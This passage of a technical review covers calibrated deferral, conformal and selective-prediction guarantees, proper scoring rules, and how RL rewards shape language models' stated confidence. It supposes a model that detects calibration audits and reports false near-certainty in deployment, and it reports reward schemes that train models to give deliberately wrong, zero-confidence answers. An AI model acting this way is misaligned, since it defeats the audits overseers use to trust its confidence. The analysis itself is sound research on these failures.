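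The invented signals A and B from the first section show what happens to a bad score. Assume that each referral has two possible answers and that the calibration cases follow the same pattern. Signal B is 0.99 on 50 of the 100 referrals, where the system is always right, and 0.95 on the other 50, where it gets 20 wrong. In those 20 cases the true answer had a probability of 0.05, so conformal calibration sets $\hat{q}$ at 0.95, and any answer with a probability of at least 0.05 passes. When the signal is 0.99, the second answer has a probability of 0.01 and fails, so the system acts. When it is 0.95, both answers pass, so the system defers those 50 cases. Signal A is 0.80 on every referral. Its $\hat{q}$ is 0.80, so both answers always pass and the system defers all 100 cases.

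A useless score therefore leads to more requests for help without lowering coverage. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that if the scores are random noise, the set is a random sample of the answers, large enough to contain the true one at the guaranteed rate. With five possible answers and a 5% error rate, random scores would produce a set with exactly one answer in about three of every 100,000 cases.

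The 95% figure is also an average over possible calibration sets, and an unlucky set can give a threshold that is too strict. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, show that for independent cases and continuous scores, coverage across calibration sets follows a Beta distribution with variance of about $\alpha(1-\alpha)/(n+2)$. With 1,000 calibration cases and a 5% error rate, the standard deviation is about 0.7 percentage points. Designers can guard against an unlucky set by aiming for slightly higher coverage than they need.

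### Robots that ask for help

KnowNo, built at Princeton and Google DeepMind, was the first well-known use of this method to make robots ask for help (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023, *Robots That Ask For Help*). A person might tell a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. A language model proposes four next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds option E, "an option not listed here". The model then picks a letter, and the probabilities it gives the five letters are the scores. If only one option passes the threshold, the robot carries it out. If several pass, it asks a human to choose among them.

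Ren and colleagues calibrated on 400 scenarios, which took about an hour and a half to label for single-step tasks. They adjusted the threshold so that the target success rate would hold for 99% of possible calibration sets. In the kitchen they set a target of 85%, and the robot's plans were right in 87% of trials. It asked for help in 67% of trials. Without help, 62% of its plans were right.

They also repeated the kitchen test without the physical robot, using GPT-3.5, which favoured options D and E and neglected A and B regardless of their content. The plans were right 87% of the time, which still met the target, but the rate of requests for help rose from 67% to 86%. This is close to a direct test of the theory, since the new model's score was plainly distorted.

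The guarantee covers only the choice of plan and assumes that the human always answers correctly. The robot sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan, which lowered its completion rate on the kitchen tasks to 76%. In a harder test, where a robot arm sorted toy food over several steps, KnowNo met its 75% target for correct plans but asked for help at least once in 92% of trials.

Later work has focused on better scores and longer tasks. *INSIGHT* (2025) studied vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into robot movements. It trained a separate network to predict from the model's token probabilities when the robot needed help, and concluded that conformal prediction was a useful baseline but policies acting over many steps need methods designed for them. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) found that a poor score produced prediction sets so large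 that the robot asked for help too often. Having the model first list what the human might have meant, with a probability for each meaning, reduced these requests while keeping coverage high.

In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) calibrate on failures of whole tasks instead of single answers. Their system, R2-VLA, includes a small network trained to predict how far the robot's proposed movement is from an expert's. For each candidate threshold for requesting help, they run complete calibration episodes and count the failures. A threshold qualifies only if so few failures would be very unlikely when the true failure rate is the maximum tolerated, after correcting for testing many thresholds. They then choose the qualifying threshold with the fewest requests for help. In simulation, with a trained expert policy in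 place of a human, R2-VLA reached its target success rate in 11 of 12 settings.

With one of the three robot models, Liu and colleagues also compared several signals on four groups of tasks:

| Signal for asking | Share of steps with a request | Average task success | Task groups below target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0% | 62.8% | 4 of 4 |
| Random | 49.0% | 65.5% | 4 of 4 |
| Image distance to stored demonstrations | 59.6% | 68.1% | 2 of 4 |
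| Entropy of the robot's action probabilities | 59.1% | 70.2% | 1 of 4 |
| Learned prediction of the robot's error | 49.0% | 72.0% | 1 of 4 |

The two calibrated but weaker signals led to more requests, as the theory predicts. Image distance also missed one target by 7.4 percentage points, which the theory doesn't predict. With 100 test runs per task, a gap of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. It may have occurred because the calibration episodes didn't fully resemble the test episodes.

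### Errors among the cases the system handles alone

The conformal bound limits errors as a share of all cases, including those the system defers. In the GPT-3.5 test, the system acted alone in only 14% of cases and the target allowed failures in 15%, so the guarantee would have held even if every unaided decision had been wrong. Coverage still holds when the score is uninformative, but the bound may then do very little to limit errors among the decisions that no human sees.

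Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, bound the error rate among the cases the system answers. Their algorithm accepts any confidence function. It sorts $m$ labelled cases by confidence and searches for a threshold in about $\log_2 m$ steps, each time halving the range that remains. At each step it counts the errors $e$ among the $m'$ cases above the threshold and finds the largest error rate $b$ that is still plausible, by solving

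$$\sum_{j=0}^{e} \binom{m'}{j} b^j (1-b)^{m'-j} = \frac{\delta}{\lceil \log_2 m \rceil}$$

where $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. If $b$ is below the target, the algorithm tries a lower threshold so that the system can answer more cases. Otherwise it tries a higher one.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, their network classified 93.5% of images correctly. They set a maximum error rate of 1% with $\delta = 0.001$ and calibrated on about 5,000 images. The system then answered 78.6% of roughly 5,000 other images and got 0.92% of those answers wrong. On the harder CIFAR-100, with a maximum error rate of 2%, it answered 21%. The error rate on test images stayed below the calculated bound in every experiment they report.

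Signal A is a bad confidence score, and no threshold on it can reduce the error rate below 20%. Geifman and El-Yaniv note that the bound can be far from the target when the confidence function is badly skewed. The algorithm returns the bound along with the threshold, so the designers learn before deployment that the signal is inadequate.

Showing that failures are rare requires a lot of data. With the settings used for CIFAR-10, 1,000 answered cases without an error lower the bound on the error rate only to about 0.94%. Certifying an error rate of 1 in 10,000 would take nearly 100,000 answered cases without an error.

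### What an average can hide

Both methods control an average, so their guarantees can hold even when the system makes the worst errors. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 cases are catastrophic if the system gets them wrong, and that the model is confidently wrong on exactly those, giving its wrong answer a probability of 0.999. A calibration set of 1,000 will contain about ten such cases. At a 5% error rate, 49 calibration scores lie above the threshold, so the ten catastrophic cases fit among them and barely affect where the threshold falls. In deployment, only the wrong answer meets the threshold in each of the 100 cases, so the system acts on all of them instead of deferring. The guarantee still holds because these failures make up 1% of cases, within the 5% allowed.

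The guarantee starts to protect these cases only if $\alpha$ is below 1%. The threshold then has to admit answers to which the model assigns a probability of 0.001 or less, so the system will defer almost every case in which a second answer reaches that probability.

Some scores spread errors more evenly between hard and easy cases. Angelopoulos and Bates note that the common score tends to give too little coverage on hard groups of cases and too much on easy ones. They describe an alternative that adds answers to the set, from most to least probable, until their total probability reaches a calibrated level. This helps when the model spreads its probability more widely on hard cases. In the example, the wrong answer already has a probability of 0.999, so the set would usually still contain only that answer.

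Setting a separate threshold for each group of cases gives a stronger guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that coverage then holds within every group, provided each threshold is computed only from that group's calibration cases. At a 5% error rate, a group with fewer than 19 calibration cases gets an infinite threshold, so every answer passes and the system always defers. Separate thresholds would protect the 100 catastrophic cases if someone could recognise them from the input. When inputs vary continuously, no method can guarantee 95% coverage at every possible input for all distributions and still produce informative sets.

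Designers can also calibrate on the harmful cases alone. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) does this for a system in which a language model rewrites a robot's instructions, which sometimes makes the robot perform worse. The system intervenes only if the predicted improvement exceeds a threshold set using only examples where intervening did harm. For a new harmful case, the predicted improvement exceeds this threshold with probability at most $\alpha$.

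The same threshold applies to every case, so nobody has to recognise a harmful one in advance. With labelled examples of the catastrophic cases above, the threshold would rise to a confidence of about 0.999. The system would then defer nearly every case below that level, but it would no longer act on most of the catastrophic ones. This works only if examples of the catastrophe are available and future catastrophes resemble them.

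### When calibration stops applying

All these guarantees require the calibration cases to represent later ones, and a change to the model can break this requirement even if the cases stay the same. R2-VLA stores the expert's corrections and uses them on later tasks. The network's weights never change, but the stored corrections can change the movement and uncertainty score that the same camera image produces. Liu and colleagues therefore collect new calibration episodes after every update to the memory, and prove that the target then holds across all rounds. Retraining a model or changing its prompt would also call for new calibration cases.

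The system's own actions can also change the cases it meets. If a robot puts an object in the wrong place, its next decision starts from a scene that may not occur in the calibration data. Ren and colleagues handle this by treating a whole task as one case. They score each task by the lowest confidence the model assigned to the correct option at any step, and calibrate on those scores. The lowest confidence meets the threshold exactly when the correct option meets it at every step, so the robot can apply the threshold one step at a time. The calibration sequences contain only correct earlier actions, but this doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the first wrong action already counts as a failure of the task. The method does not cover effects that last from one task to the next, such as people giving vaguer instructions once they trust the robot.

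Weighting the calibration data can correct for some changes in the population. If a hospital starts to see older patients, its engineers can give more weight to the older patients in the calibration set, provided they can estimate how the mix of patients has changed. This assumes that the model performs on each kind of patient as it did during calibration.

A model that recognises tests could violate that assumption deliberately. Suppose it is right 80% of the time and reports its uncertainty faithfully on the calibration cases, but in deployment always assigns a probability of 0.999 to its chosen answer. Only that answer would pass in each case, so the system would never defer, and coverage would be 80% instead of 95%. Weighting could not correct this, because the calibration set would contain no examples of how the model behaves when it doesn't detect a test. Rabanser combines audits of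 calibration with cryptographic proofs that the reported confidence comes from the audited model. The proofs would expose an operator who swapped in another model, but not a single model that behaves differently when it detects an audit.

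## Can a training objective reward a model for admitting ignorance?

A bad confidence score leaves the conformal guarantee intact but makes the system defer more often, so designers still want training to produce a good one. A suitable training objective rewards a model for honestly reporting the probability of an outcome. But if the model reports its epistemic uncertainty, no objective that compares each report with a single outcome can make honesty the uniquely best policy. With two independent outcomes per case, an objective can reward honest reports of variance.

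### Scoring a probability

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability $q$ and reports $r$. The Brier score is a penalty of $(y-r)^2$, where $y$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. By the forecaster's own belief, the average penalty is

$$q(1-r)^2 + (1-q)r^2 = q(1-q) + (r-q)^2$$

The first term doesn't depend on the report, and the second is zero only when $r = q$. If $q$ is 2/3, the expected penalty is 0.222 for the honest report, 0.277 for a report of 0.9 and 0.333 for a report of 1.

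A scoring rule is proper if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) gives the Brier score and the log score as examples. The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It is also called cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers and language models.

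Some natural-looking penalties are not proper. Under the absolute error $|y-r|$, a forecaster who believes the probability is 2/3 has an expected penalty of 0.444 for reporting 2/3 and 0.333 for reporting 1, so the forecaster does best by exaggerating.

A proper scoring rule rewards a forecaster for stating its belief, even if the belief is wrong. A network with too little capacity or training may also fail to minimize the loss. Still, the rule rewards accurate probabilities, and Chow's threshold needs only the probability of being right.

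### Scoring a belief about a probability

Other deferral rules need more than this probability. For example, Cohen and colleagues' imitator asks for help when its models of the demonstrator make different predictions, not when her behaviour is random. A network can support such a rule only if it also reports its uncertainty about its own probabilities.

A coin with an unknown probability of heads, $\theta$, has landed heads three times in four tosses. If every value of $\theta$ was equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives a belief proportional to $\theta^3(1-\theta)$, which is called the Beta(4,2) distribution. Its mean is 2/3 and its variance is 0.032. A learner that had seen 3,999 heads in 5,998 tosses would also forecast heads with probability 2/3, but the variance of its belief would be only 0.00004.

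*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) explains what such a variance means under the Brier score. Total uncertainty is the learner's expected penalty, which is 0.222 here. Aleatoric uncertainty is the penalty that would remain if the learner knew the true bias, and it averages 0.190. Epistemic uncertainty is the difference, 0.032.

To express this part, a network can output a distribution $Q$ over possible biases instead of a single probability. Researchers call $Q$ a second-order distribution. One way to train such a network is to average the Brier score over the biases in $Q$. If $Q$ has mean $m$ and variance $v$, then

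$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim Q}\bigl[(y-\theta)^2\bigr] = (y-m)^2 + v$$

The penalty increases by the variance of the reported distribution. For the next toss of the coin, an honest report of Beta(4,2) has an expected penalty of 0.254, while a claim to know that the bias is exactly 2/3 has one of 0.222. The false claim's penalty is 0.032 lower whether the coin lands heads or tails. Even a claim to know that the bias is 3/4 has a lower expected penalty than the honest report, at 0.229.

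This would disable a deferral rule based on the variance. If the rule is to defer whenever the variance exceeds 0.01, an honest learner whose forecast stays near 2/3 defers for about the first 20 tosses, while a learner that minimises the averaged Brier score never defers.

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) prove this for a class of losses. They require a second-order loss to make the reported uncertainty fall, on average, as data accumulate, and to make the report eventually settle on the true probability. They show that averaging any convex loss over $Q$, including the Brier and log scores, violates the first requirement. By Jensen's inequality, the loss at the mean of $Q$ is never greater than the average loss over $Q$, so some report that puts all its weight on one bias always attains the lowest loss. In training, that bias is the observed frequency, which is 3/4 after the four tosses.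 After a single toss that lands heads, the learner would report with no uncertainty that the coin always lands heads.

Designers of such networks usually add a penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, for reports that differ from a uniform distribution. Bengs and colleagues prove that a small enough $\lambda$ still produces complete certainty at every sample size, while a large enough one prevents the report from converging to the truth. With the Brier score, the best report is close to a bell curve centered on the forecast, with a variance of about $\lambda/2$. This variance doesn't depend on the number of tosses, so a $\lambda$ of about 0.08 would roughly match the honest variance after four tosses but produce the same variance after four million.

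Their two ranges for $\lambda$ may leave a gap in which neither theorem applies. A designer could also reduce $\lambda$ as data accumulate, although Bengs and colleagues object that the designer would then be controlling the uncertainty from outside. In their simulations, the reported spread narrowed with more tosses but didn't track the evidence. After 100,000 tosses with $\lambda = 0.5$, the report had an entropy of 2.7 bits both for a fair coin and for one that lands heads 5% of the time. A Bayesian posterior would have about 2.7 bits for the fair coin and 1.5 for the biased one.

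### Why a different loss doesn't help

These results left open whether somebody could invent a better loss. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) therefore considered every loss $L(Q, y)$ that compares a second-order report with one outcome. They asked whether a learner with belief $B$ would minimise its expected loss by reporting $B$. For a coin, that expected loss is

$$b\,L(Q,1) + (1-b)\,L(Q,0)$$

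where $b$ is the mean of $B$. Nothing else about the belief appears in the formula. The learner that has seen four tosses and the one that has seen 5,998 both have $b = 2/3$, so every report has the same expected loss for both of them. If a report is best for one, it is best for the other. No loss of this kind can therefore be strictly proper, because it would have to make a different report uniquely best for each.

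Bengs and colleagues word their theorem differently. It says that a loss can't be proper, even if other reports may tie with the truthful one, when it meets either of two conditions. The first condition covers nearly continuous losses for which a report scores better on an outcome exactly when its mean gives that outcome a higher probability. Their proof takes a learner that is almost sure of tails and argues that it would do better by claiming complete certainty. The second covers losses that can favour a report even though it gives the actual outcome a lower probability, for example because a penalty pushes reports towards the uniform distribution. They acknowledge that the two conditions don't cover every loss. They also prove a version for numerical outcomes and show that it applies to deep evidential regression, a popular method.

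The first part, as worded in the January 2023 preprint, seems too strong. The Brier score of the reported mean, $(y-m)^2$, meets the first condition, and an honest report is among those that score best, so the score is proper. But it doesn't depend on the reported variance. Training on it therefore rewards neither accurate reporting nor misreporting of epistemic uncertainty, and the spread a learner reports will depend on other features of the network and its training.

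A system can still calculate its uncertainty in another way. Bayes' rule gives Beta(4,2) for the coin without any second-order loss, but it requires choosing a prior. Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning about epistemic uncertainty has to be Bayesian. The argument does not apply to first-order probabilities, including those in rewards that combine correctness with stated confidence, or to losses that depend on more than one outcome per report. If the loss depended on two tosses of the same coin, the learner's expected loss would also involve the average of $\theta^2$, and hence the variance.

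### Two answers to the same question

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) collects two independent answers to each training question, for instance from two experts. It trains a model to predict the first answer, then to predict the second after seeing the first. If the model already captures how experts would answer, seeing the first answer won't change its prediction of the second, so a change shows that the model was missing some information.

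After training, nobody has to supply a second expert. The model gives its own answer $y$ a probability $p(y)$. It then receives $y$ as if an expert had given it and produces a new probability, $p(y \mid y)$. The estimated epistemic variance is

$$V(y) = p(y)\,\bigl[\,p(y \mid y) - p(y)\,\bigr]$$

For a coin, $p(y)\,p(y \mid y)$ is the probability of two heads, which equals the average of $\theta^2$. Subtracting the square of the average $\theta$ gives the variance of the belief about $\theta$.

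| Belief about the coin | Probability of heads | After seeing one head | $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be fair | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Every bias equally likely | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.083 |
| Beta(4,2) | 2/3 | 5/7 | 0.032 |
| Two heads or two tails, equally likely | 1/2 | 1 | 0.25 |

The probability of a pair of tosses is a first-order probability, so a proper scoring rule rewards an honest report of it. A learner whose distribution over a coin's bias is Beta(4,2) should give two heads a probability of 0.476. If it instead treats the bias as known to be 2/3, it gives 0.444. This error and similar ones for the other outcomes raise its expected log loss by about 0.01 per pair. This gives the learner a small incentive to report its uncertainty honestly, which the averaged Brier score does not.

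Johnson and colleagues prove that a model with calibrated predictions of pairs also reports the right variance, in the following sense. Among all the questions that the model treats alike, $V$ equals the variance of the true probabilities around the model's prediction. This leads to a confidence interval. For any $\beta$ between 0 and 1, the true probability lies within

$$\sqrt{V/\beta}$$

of the prediction for at least a share $1-\beta$ of such questions. The interval is wide. With $V = 0.032$ and $\beta = 0.05$ it extends 0.80 to either side, which excludes nothing. To pin the coin's bias down to within 0.1 at the same level, the learner would need about 440 tosses.

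A second theorem drops the assumption that the model is calibrated. It applies to questions with two possible answers, coded 0 and 1, and requires a separate calibration set with two answers per question. For each question, one multiplies the two prediction errors:

$$(y_1 - \hat p)(y_2 - \hat p)$$

Because the answers are independent, their randomness cancels on average, and the expected product is the squared gap between $\hat p$ and the true probability. The algorithm divides each product by the variance the model claimed, with a small minimum to avoid dividing by a number near zero, and averages the results to show how far the model understates its error. It then widens the intervals by an upper confidence limit on this ratio. As in conformal prediction, a bad report widens the interval but doesn't break the guarantee, which holds on average over questions.

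For questions with many possible answers, Johnson and colleagues use the ratio $p(y)/p(y \mid y)$ as a confidence score. This is the probability the model gives an answer, divided by the probability it gives the same answer after being shown it as an expert's response. If the model is calibrated on pairs of expert answers and answers only when the ratio is at least 0.95, at most 5% of its answers will be ones that the experts would never give. They tested this on a small language model trained to make true statements about digits of π. When asked about the 2,506th digit, which it hadn't learned, the model gave "Sure, that's six" a probability of 0.8%. This rose to 3.2% after it was shown that answer, so its confidence score was only 0.25.

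The share of false statements mostly stayed within the bound. But the ratio sometimes exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and on rare malformed answers it reached about 10,000. A rule that accepted any answer with a high ratio would have accepted these too, so Johnson and colleagues recommend rejecting answers whose ratio is far from 1 in either direction.

They also compared the method with others on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people. The task was to predict what share of people would choose each label. An ensemble of eight networks reported an average variance of 0.014, but its actual squared error was 0.053. The best pair-trained network reported a variance of 0.054 and had an error of 0.052, and it identified the photographs as accurately as the ensemble. On a harder version, with scrambled pixels and extra classes, the ensemble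 still reported 0.014 while its error rose to 0.148. The pair-trained network reported 0.153, and its error was 0.150.

In another test, which more closely resembles deferral, a model learned to imitate experts who cross a frozen lake and always avoid its one unsafe patch, but the model was shown the patch's location only half the time. When the location was hidden, a model that simply imitated the experts would have picked a path across the lake at random. Rejecting any path whose ratio was more than 0.05 away from 1 left only the routes around the lake.

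### What the extra answers have to be

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, explain why one label per example is not enough to distinguish a model's ignorance from real ambiguity. Suppose a model can't tell a large group of X-rays apart and gives each one a 50% chance of showing a bone that needs a cast. The scans may all be ambiguous, or half may clearly need a cast and half clearly not. If one doctor labels each scan, the labels split evenly in both cases. If two doctors label each scan independently, they disagree on roughly half the scans in the first case and on none in the second.

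Many outcomes, such as whether a patient recovers, happen only once, but it is easier to collect several opinions on the same case. The four rheumatologists in Roberts's experiment each sorted the same 20 referrals, which is the kind of data the method needs if they worked independently. If one doctor sees another's label first, the two will agree too often, and the model will overstate its epistemic uncertainty. It is more dangerous if every doctor misreads a certain kind of scan in the same way. Because the model measures its distance from the doctors' answers and not from the truth, it can learn to predict those answers perfectly and report no uncertainty.

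Ahdritz and colleagues extend the method from two answers to any number $k$. Their ideal, higher-order calibration, requires the reported distribution to match the spread of true probabilities among the cases that the model treats alike. With $k$ answers per case, one can estimate the first $k$ moments of that spread, so two answers give its mean and variance. The distance from the ideal shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{k}$. Two answers are enough to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty under the Brier score, but the entropy formula from the first section needs more than two.

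They also show how to add this to a finished model. Engineers group cases by the model's prediction, collect $k$ answers for each case in a calibration set, and report the distribution of answer shares in each group. On CIFAR-10H, the estimates of aleatoric uncertainty became more accurate as $k$ grew, with a clear benefit beyond $k = 2$. But the amount of data required also grows quickly with $k$. With ten classes, an error of 0.05 and a 5% chance of failure, their bound requires about 33,000 cases per group when $k = 2$ and about 51 million when $k = 10$. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary, and the experiment used only 5,000 images for calibration.

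A check that needs only one label per input would be much easier to run. *Can we trust our models?* (Hoarau, 2026) proposes one called epistemic calibration. It requires that, among all cases where a model reports the same second-order distribution, the event happens as often as the mean of that distribution predicts. The check can expose a model that reports wide and narrow distributions with the same mean when the event happens at a different rate for each. However, it constrains only the mean. Suppose a model predicts flips of many coins whose biases follow Beta(4,2), and reports with certainty that each coin's bias is exactly 2/3. Heads come up two thirds of the time, so the model passes despite reporting zero variance.

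## What does reinforcement learning do to the confidence a language model states?

A proper scoring rule rewards an honest probability, but developers seldom apply one to the confidence a language model states in words. Training often ends with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model generates answers, a grader gives each one a reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. If the grader rewards only correctness, the stated confidence has no effect on the reward. If the grader also scores the confidence, the model can become well calibrated, but a badly weighted score can train it to give wrong answers on purpose.

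### Stated confidence in 2026

Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited the roughly 3-billion-parameter language model that runs on Apple devices and that Apple makes available to app developers. On about 2,900 factual questions, the model stated an average confidence of 98.8% but was right roughly 29% of the time, giving an ECE of 0.70. A model whose confidence hardly varies will have a large ECE on any hard set of questions, so Pandey and colleagues give more weight to the AUROC, which was 0.47, slightly below the 0.5 expected from random ranking. Three open models of similar size, from Google, Meta and Mistral, had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52.

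The same model gave confident answers to 69% of 110 questions with a false premise, such as questions about things that don't exist. It refused 18% of 310 harmless requests to summarise a text. When the team asked it each question five times, agreement among the answers separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.53 for stated confidence on the same task. The repeated answers therefore contained information about the model's errors that its stated confidence left out.

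Some agents state their confidence after every reasoning step so that the software can backtrack when that confidence drops. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (Theron, 2026) tested whether it drops when the reasoning goes wrong. Four open models with 7 to 14.7 billion parameters solved mathematics problems and stated two percentages after each step, one for that step and one for the solution so far. Claude Opus 5.5, which couldn't see these percentages, located the first wrong step in each faulty solution and matched a human check in 28 of 30 cases.

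Average confidence at the first wrong step was between 95.1% and 99.9% across 2,017 faulty solutions, all to problems that the same model solved on other attempts. Confidence fell by 10 points or more at 8.7% of the errors in the Llama model and at no more than 1.6% of those in any other model. The AUROC of confidence for separating sound steps from faulty ones at the same position was between 0.500 and 0.561.

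Theron then edited the stated confidence at the step containing the error and let the model continue. The models corrected their error 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points more often when the stated confidence was 10% instead of 95%. The share of problems they solved fell by up to 22.8 points when the same edit was made at a correct step. The models could use low stated confidence to correct errors, but they rarely stated low confidence when they made a mistake.

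Neither study isolates the effect of RL, because both tested finished models. Comparing one model before and after RL gives more direct evidence.

### Rewarding only correct answers

The usual reward for reasoning tasks is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If the model also states a confidence, that number does not affect the reward, so the reward gives no incentive for accurate confidence. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves that abstaining is never optimal under such grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

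Published benchmarks also reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular ones and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained. Developers use such scores to choose among training methods, so a method that makes a model more cautious can look worse.

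In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured how rewarding a model only for correctness affects the confidence it states. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, where each answer depends on facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the training questions, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They also tested it on six unrelated question sets.

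| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on other tasks | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, plus a second model that predicts errors | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness plus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

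The base model was already badly overconfident. Correctness-only training reduced its ECE on HotpotQA, but only because the model got more answers right. After training, its ECE of 0.37 equals its error rate and its AUROC is 0.50, as expected from a model that states 100% confidence every time. On the other tasks, accuracy hardly improved and the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46, which again equals the error rate.

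### Adding a score for the confidence

The last row of the table shows the reward that Damani and colleagues propose. Let $z$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $c$ be the stated confidence. The reward is

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

so the model earns a point for being right and pays a Brier penalty for its confidence. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

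$$p^2 - (c-p)^2$$

For any answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $c$ equals $p$, the probability that the answer is right. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The reward scores a single probability and doesn't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

Accuracy on HotpotQA fell by less than a percentage point, and the ECE fell to 0.03. Damani and colleagues trained separate models for mathematics problems, where the ECE was 0.10, compared with 0.26 for correctness-only training, and accuracy was almost the same. The second model, trained to predict errors, ranked answers better on these problems, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67.

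Most of the improvement came from the new reward, not from the accompanying instruction to analyse possible mistakes before stating a confidence. The correctness-only model still had an ECE of 0.34 on HotpotQA when it received the same instruction, and the model trained with the Brier term had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis.

Calibration was much worse outside the training task, where the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.21, large enough to make a deferral threshold unreliable. The model also sometimes gave incompatible answers to the same question on different attempts, with confidences that added up to more than 100%.

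### When a wrong answer earns more

The Brier term works in this reward because its weight is small enough. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, worked out which combinations are safe. They describe a reward scheme by two functions of the stated confidence, $f(c)$ for a right answer and $g(c)$ for a wrong one. The expected reward is

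$$E(c,p) = p\,f(c) + (1-p)\,g(c)$$

They call a scheme non-hackable if it meets three conditions:

1. Interpretability: as $c$ rises, $f(c)$ never falls and $g(c)$ never rises.
2. Proper scoring: for every $p$, no report earns more on average than $c = p$.
3. Best effort: the reward for an honest report, $E(p,p)$, never falls as $p$ rises.

Ordinary scoring rules can violate the third condition because a language model, unlike a weather forecaster, produces the outcome it is predicting. It can make the correctness of its answer easier to predict by giving one that is certainly wrong.

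Their theorem turns the conditions into a simple check. For smooth $f$ and $g$, a scheme meets all three if and only if there is a function $h$ with

$$h(c) = \frac{f'(c)}{c-1} = \frac{g'(c)}{c} \le 0 \quad\text{for all } c, \qquad\text{and}\qquad f(0^+) \ge g(0^+)$$

where $0^+$ means a confidence just above zero. The equality follows from requiring the slope of $E(c,p)$ to be zero at $c = p$, and the sign of $h$ makes that point a maximum. The slope of $E(p,p)$ is $f(p) - g(p)$, the difference between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer. This difference never shrinks as confidence rises, so it is enough to check it near zero. If $h$ is negative everywhere, honesty is the uniquely best policy. Correctness-only reward has $h = 0$, so it passes the check but gives no reason to prefer one confidence over another.

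If the Brier penalty has a weight $k$, then $f(c) = 1 - k(1-c)^2$ and $g(c) = -kc^2$. This gives $h = -2k$, as required, but near zero confidence a right answer earns about $1-k$ and a wrong one about 0. The scheme is therefore non-hackable only if $k$ is at most 1.

Consider a model with a 30% chance of answering a question correctly. With $k = 2$, an honest attempt at 30% confidence earns $1 - 2(0.7)^2 = 0.02$ if it is right and $-2(0.3)^2 = -0.18$ if it is wrong, for an average of $-0.12$. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence always earns 0, which is more. With $k = 1$, the honest attempt earns 0.09 on average, so it is worth making. The table gives the average reward for an honest attempt at questions of different difficulty.

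| Reward | 30% chance of being right | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness plus Brier ($k=1$) | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Correctness plus doubled Brier ($k=2$) | −0.12 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| Correctness plus log score | −0.31 | −0.07 | 0.57 |
| Brier score alone | −0.21 | −0.24 | −0.09 |

With the doubled penalty, giving up scores higher than an honest attempt on any question the model would get right less than half the time. With the log score, the threshold is about 65%. Without a reward for correctness, giving up scores higher unless the model is certain to be right. The model doesn't need to plan ahead to learn to give up. If some of its responses happen to be nonsense with a confidence of zero, and these score higher than its honest attempts, training makes them more common.

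### What happened in training

Tan and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 under each scheme. The table shows the share of correct answers on a version of HotpotQA with some source paragraphs removed, and on parts of two collections of mathematics problems.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
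| Correctness only | 0.627 | 0.425 | 0.210 | 0.531 | 0.323 |
| Correctness plus Brier | 0.632 | 0.418 | 0.203 | 0.511 | 0.312 |
| Correctness plus doubled Brier | 0.530 | 0.232 | 0.096 | 0.000 | 0.319 |
| Correctness plus log score | 0.202 | 0.062 | 0.020 | 0.000 | 0.275 |
| Brier score alone | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

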